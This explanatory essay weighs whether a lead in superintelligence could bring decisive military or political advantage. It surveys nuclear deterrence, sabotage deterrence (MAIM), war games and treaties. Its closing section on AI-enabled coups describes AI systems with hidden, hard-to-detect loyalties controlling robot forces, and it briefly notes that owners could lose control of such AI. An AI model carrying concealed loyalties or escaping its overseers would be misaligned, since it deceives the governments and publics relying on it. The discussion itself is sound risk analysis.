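Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that all of this could happen. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to do the work of a billion scientists working day and night. It might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories might build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI began to improve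 itself very rapidly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a more limited goal. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving the United States and its allies with by far the strongest armed forces in the world. These countries still could not safely attack Russia, which kept its nuclear weapons. Amodei's coalition could therefore have the superiority he wants without a decisive strategic advantage.

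### Is the lead long enough?

We can already check part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected Western companies to be well ahead by default, with better methods equivalent to perhaps 10 or even 100 times more computing power within a few years. He also expected China to steal those methods and match American models unless the companies improved their security very soon. The American lead is about four to eight months by most estimates, which falls between these two forecasts.

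Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of around two years, so that the leader would have time to slow down for safety, and warned that two months would leave no margin. The real lead is much closer to two months than to two years. His case for domination now depends mostly on AI improving so fast that a lead of months is enough.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect a decisive advantage think that beyond a certain point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely or even extend it. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts this. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he points out that Chinese companies are not years behind and are well placed to follow. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no reason to think the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since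 it could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

In his Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen leaves the question open. Getting the bomb second or third may have mattered little during the Cold War, but the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. A short monopoly is worth far more to a country already fighting for its survival.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doesn't expect a single moment when one country pulls away. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will come from many small steps and will arrive in some fields long before others. Many of its benefits will take years to appear, because people have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. As Kokotajlo argued, gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead if it is fast enough. Mazarr's point about uneven progress is harder to answer, because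 a country that leads in software may still need years to catch up in shipbuilding.

### Turning AI into military power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, concludes that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. The report lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. If the first country to build AGI lost control of it, that country could end up weaker than before.

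In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why turning an AI lead into military power takes time. Even if an AI designs a brilliant swarm of drones, somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things and know things that others don't. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on its government and society as well as its AI.

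Aschenbrenner answers that robots will eventually do all this work. But people will have to build the first robot factories, and a short lead leaves little time for that. If a leader is six months ahead and needs two years to produce its new weapons, its rival will have equally good AI for the last eighteen months. The rival may still be behind in weapons, but it can spend that time designing ways to counter the leader's.

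Weaker armies have often found such ways. In *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, a study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, Tollast and Watling (2026) used cases from wars since 1939 to examine how to fight a better-equipped enemy. Both work at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They warn that their sample is small and their conclusions are not definitive.

Tollast and Watling distinguish an ordinary advantage from "overmatch", a gap so large that one side should win any direct fight. A good pilot in a Russian Su-35S can threaten a somewhat better American F-16V, but would struggle to detect an F-22. Overmatch in one area may not extend to others. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, Russian fighters could blind the radar of Ukraine's aircraft and shoot from beyond their range. Ukraine's ground-based missiles were also inferior to Russia's, but they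 were good enough to close the country's airspace once their crews recovered from the initial surprise.

The weaker side can also choose battles in which the enemy's best equipment is of little use. In the 1982 Falklands War, British ships stayed well to the east of the islands, so Argentine aircraft had to fly to the limit of their range to reach them. Argentina's fast interceptors could not stay to fight, and Britain shot down 23 aircraft in air combat without losing any. In its war with Chad in the 1980s, Libya had bombers, attack helicopters and tanks, while Chad at first had none. Chad later obtained anti-tank missiles, portable anti-aircraft missiles and American satellite intelligence. The satellite images arrived slowly and lacked detail, but Libyan units took so long to redeploy that this hardly mattered. Chad inflicted several major defeats on them in 1987.

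Enemies also learn about a weapon from seeing it used. Aschenbrenner's main example is the ground war of 1991, in which the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in 100 hours and lost 31. Tollast and Watling note that similar air power was far less effective against Serbia later in the 1990s. Serbian forces were better trained than Iraq's, had seen what the technology could do, and reduced its effect with simple countermeasures.

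These cases show that a large technological advantage often brings less than its owner expects. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might produce overmatch in many areas at once. Tollast and Watling also find that most methods of resisting a better-equipped enemy require the weaker side to hide its forces and find the enemy's. AI may be especially good at analysing huge amounts of sensor data. If that analysis let the leader see nearly everything, dispersal and ambush would stop working.

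### Getting past nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and missile-carrying trucks. Millions of mouse-sized drones might sneak into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons, and thousands of interceptors might target each surviving missile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack command centres too quickly for the defender to respond.

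Fearon doubts that any of this would be reliable enough. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and if the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A cyberattack that disabled all the weapons together would avoid this problem, but Fearon thinks a government could prevent it by keeping the control systems off all outside networks.

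Missile defence has the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders said they had stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. If they had been nuclear, about three would have got through. A country that feared better defences could also smuggle bombs into enemy cities in advance, and Fearon seems to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

He uses North Korea to show how little wealth helps against nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny fraction of its wealth, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. By this argument, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

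Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake, such as a government fighting for its survival, may win even with worse weapons. Better technology could still decide a limited war over less important territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Winning such a war would be a real gain, but it would fall far short of world domination.

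The main weakness in Fearon's argument is that it assumes the defender has time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If an AI took only months to find a way to track submarines, no navy could replace its fleet in time. Decoys and bombers kept in the air would be quicker to arrange, though perhaps less secure. Fearon also admits he has no answer if AI can control the minds of a country's leaders.

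An attacker might not wait until it was certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the minimum value that victory must have before a first strike is worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the investment the attack requires. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, victory must be worth at least 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%. The figure falls to 122 at 90% and to about 20 at 99%. Technology that improves the odds could therefore make an attack much more tempting before it makes success certain. But a leader would have to trust the estimate of 99%, and Fearon doubts that any AI could justify such a number for an operation nobody has tested.

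For the race to AGI, the same paper instead assumes that the winner dominates absolutely, so the loser cannot retaliate and deterrence fails. The assumption is useful for studying how people would behave if they believed in a decisive advantage, but it isn't evidence that the winner would have one.

### Would rivals stop the leader?

Rivals might act while the leader was still developing its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). They argue that no great power would let a rival approach a monopoly on superintelligence, because it might then be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. The threatened power would sabotage the rival's project, first by secretly interfering with the AI's training and, if necessary, by damaging data centres. If every country expected this response, none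 would dare to race for a monopoly.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims. Delaney imagines that the United States is ahead and China responds. Each probability in the table is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | A reason to doubt it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
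| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it | 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | It might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up anyway | 60% |
| The United States backs down | It might escalate, or move its AI to protected sites underground | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates, which are one person's judgements, gives about a 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage hold the United States back. The remaining 75% includes cases in which China leaves American AI alone because it expects to keep up, so it is not the chance of American domination.

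Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat is not believable. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland. Spies could not reliably tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. Delaney replies that unclear limits can also deter, and that a country could begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage to show how seriously it took the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway.

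Making sabotage an effective deterrent would require odd policies. Delaney explains that its supporters might want countries to put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid the very strongest computer security, so that rivals could see what they were doing. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to protect and disperse their equipment so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making a country's AI harder to disrupt.

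The leading country might attack to protect its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war is unlikely, but they think a country is relatively more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The United States never started such a war while it had a nuclear monopoly.

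### The danger of expecting a decisive lead

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. RAND researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. A state might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was clearly starting to improve explosively.

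Katzke and Futerman use this point against people who want the United States to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat any army, and argue that rivals would therefore see the American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Rivals would hold back only if they did not understand the project's importance, did not know about it, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility conflicts with the belief that everyone is racing. Such a large project would be very hard to keep secret, and if a rival expects to win, an American victory is doubtful.

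An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the very rapid progress that a decisive lead would require also makes control hardest, though they do not estimate how likely the owner is to lose control. Whoever did control the AI would gain enormous power at home, so a project meant to protect American democracy could destroy it.

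Strategists conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other did, but would race if it expected the other to race. Suppose a country values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, it should race whatever its rival did. The argument therefore depends on whether governments prefer a reliable agreement to victory.

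The greatest difficulty is making such an agreement reliable. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Today's leading companies sell versions of their best models to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was fanciful because either side could too easily break it and race ahead. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but agreed only to set up a channel for further talks.

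Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open AI race might be more stable than a slower one, because the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. But Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks racing encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

### How people behave in war games

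*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked the government for support.

Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last. The exercise is good evidence that officials' beliefs would shape their response, but it cannot show which beliefs are correct.

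Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on a longer series of games called Intelligence Rising, which simulates possible futures with AI. They conclude, from the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also found that the interests of companies and countries were hard to reconcile. But a game's designers decide in advance what AI can do and how quickly it improves, and if the rules make a lead very valuable, players will race for it.

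### Countries, alliances and companies

The obstacles differ from one actor to another. A superpower already has nuclear weapons, a large army and the industry to produce new equipment. If it led in AI, its main obstacles would be other nuclear powers and the time needed to build an arsenal.

An alliance would have fewer opponents because some of the strongest potential ones would be members. But the members would have to agree on how to use their advantage, and the weaker ones would worry about what the strongest might do with it later. An alliance like the one Amodei proposes is therefore better suited to defending its members than to ruling everyone else.

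A company that developed the best AI first would still have no army or nuclear weapons. Its data centres would be in countries whose governments could send in the police or cut off the electricity. Even with a large lead, it would need a government's protection long before it could challenge other states. In RAND's exercise, the company that reached AGI turned to the government for help immediately.

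### Capturing a state from within

A small group that takes over its own government can avoid most of these obstacles. At the start, it needs enough power over the people at home who could stop it, but no lead over the rest of the world. If it succeeds, it gains the state's army, tax revenue and nuclear weapons at once. Nuclear deterrence would then protect the group, because other countries could not safely invade to remove it.

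*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), is the most detailed study of this danger. As Fearon summarises it, the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officials might create a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. That loyalty could be hard to detect, and the systems might come to control armies of robots and drones.

People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can warn the public or refuse to carry out orders. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings. AI systems with hidden loyalties would be especially dangerous, because a government might put them in charge of its weapons without knowing whom they served.

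The argument is weakest on timing. A group with loyal software but no robots would still depend on human soldiers, and armed forces have strong reasons to test any system before giving it control of weapons. Several companies also have AI of similar quality, so the group's opponents could use a rival's models to look for hidden loyalties. These protections would weaken if one company got far ahead, or if officials skipped the usual checks for fear of losing a race with another country.

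Fearon's doubts about AI's power over people also apply to coups. He considers it fanciful that AI could quickly make a huge majority of people believe whatever its owner wanted, and thinks it more likely to increase distrust and division. But a coup doesn't need a majority, and distrust might even help the plotters if it kept their opponents from acting together. Fearon also accepts that if AI did give its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

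Taking over one country would not give the group control of the others. North Korea's rulers have almost complete power at home and very little abroad. A group that captured the United States or China would be in a far better position, because it could direct the whole economy towards AI and weapons without answering to voters or a party. It would still face other countries' nuclear weapons, and those countries would have a new reason to work together against it.
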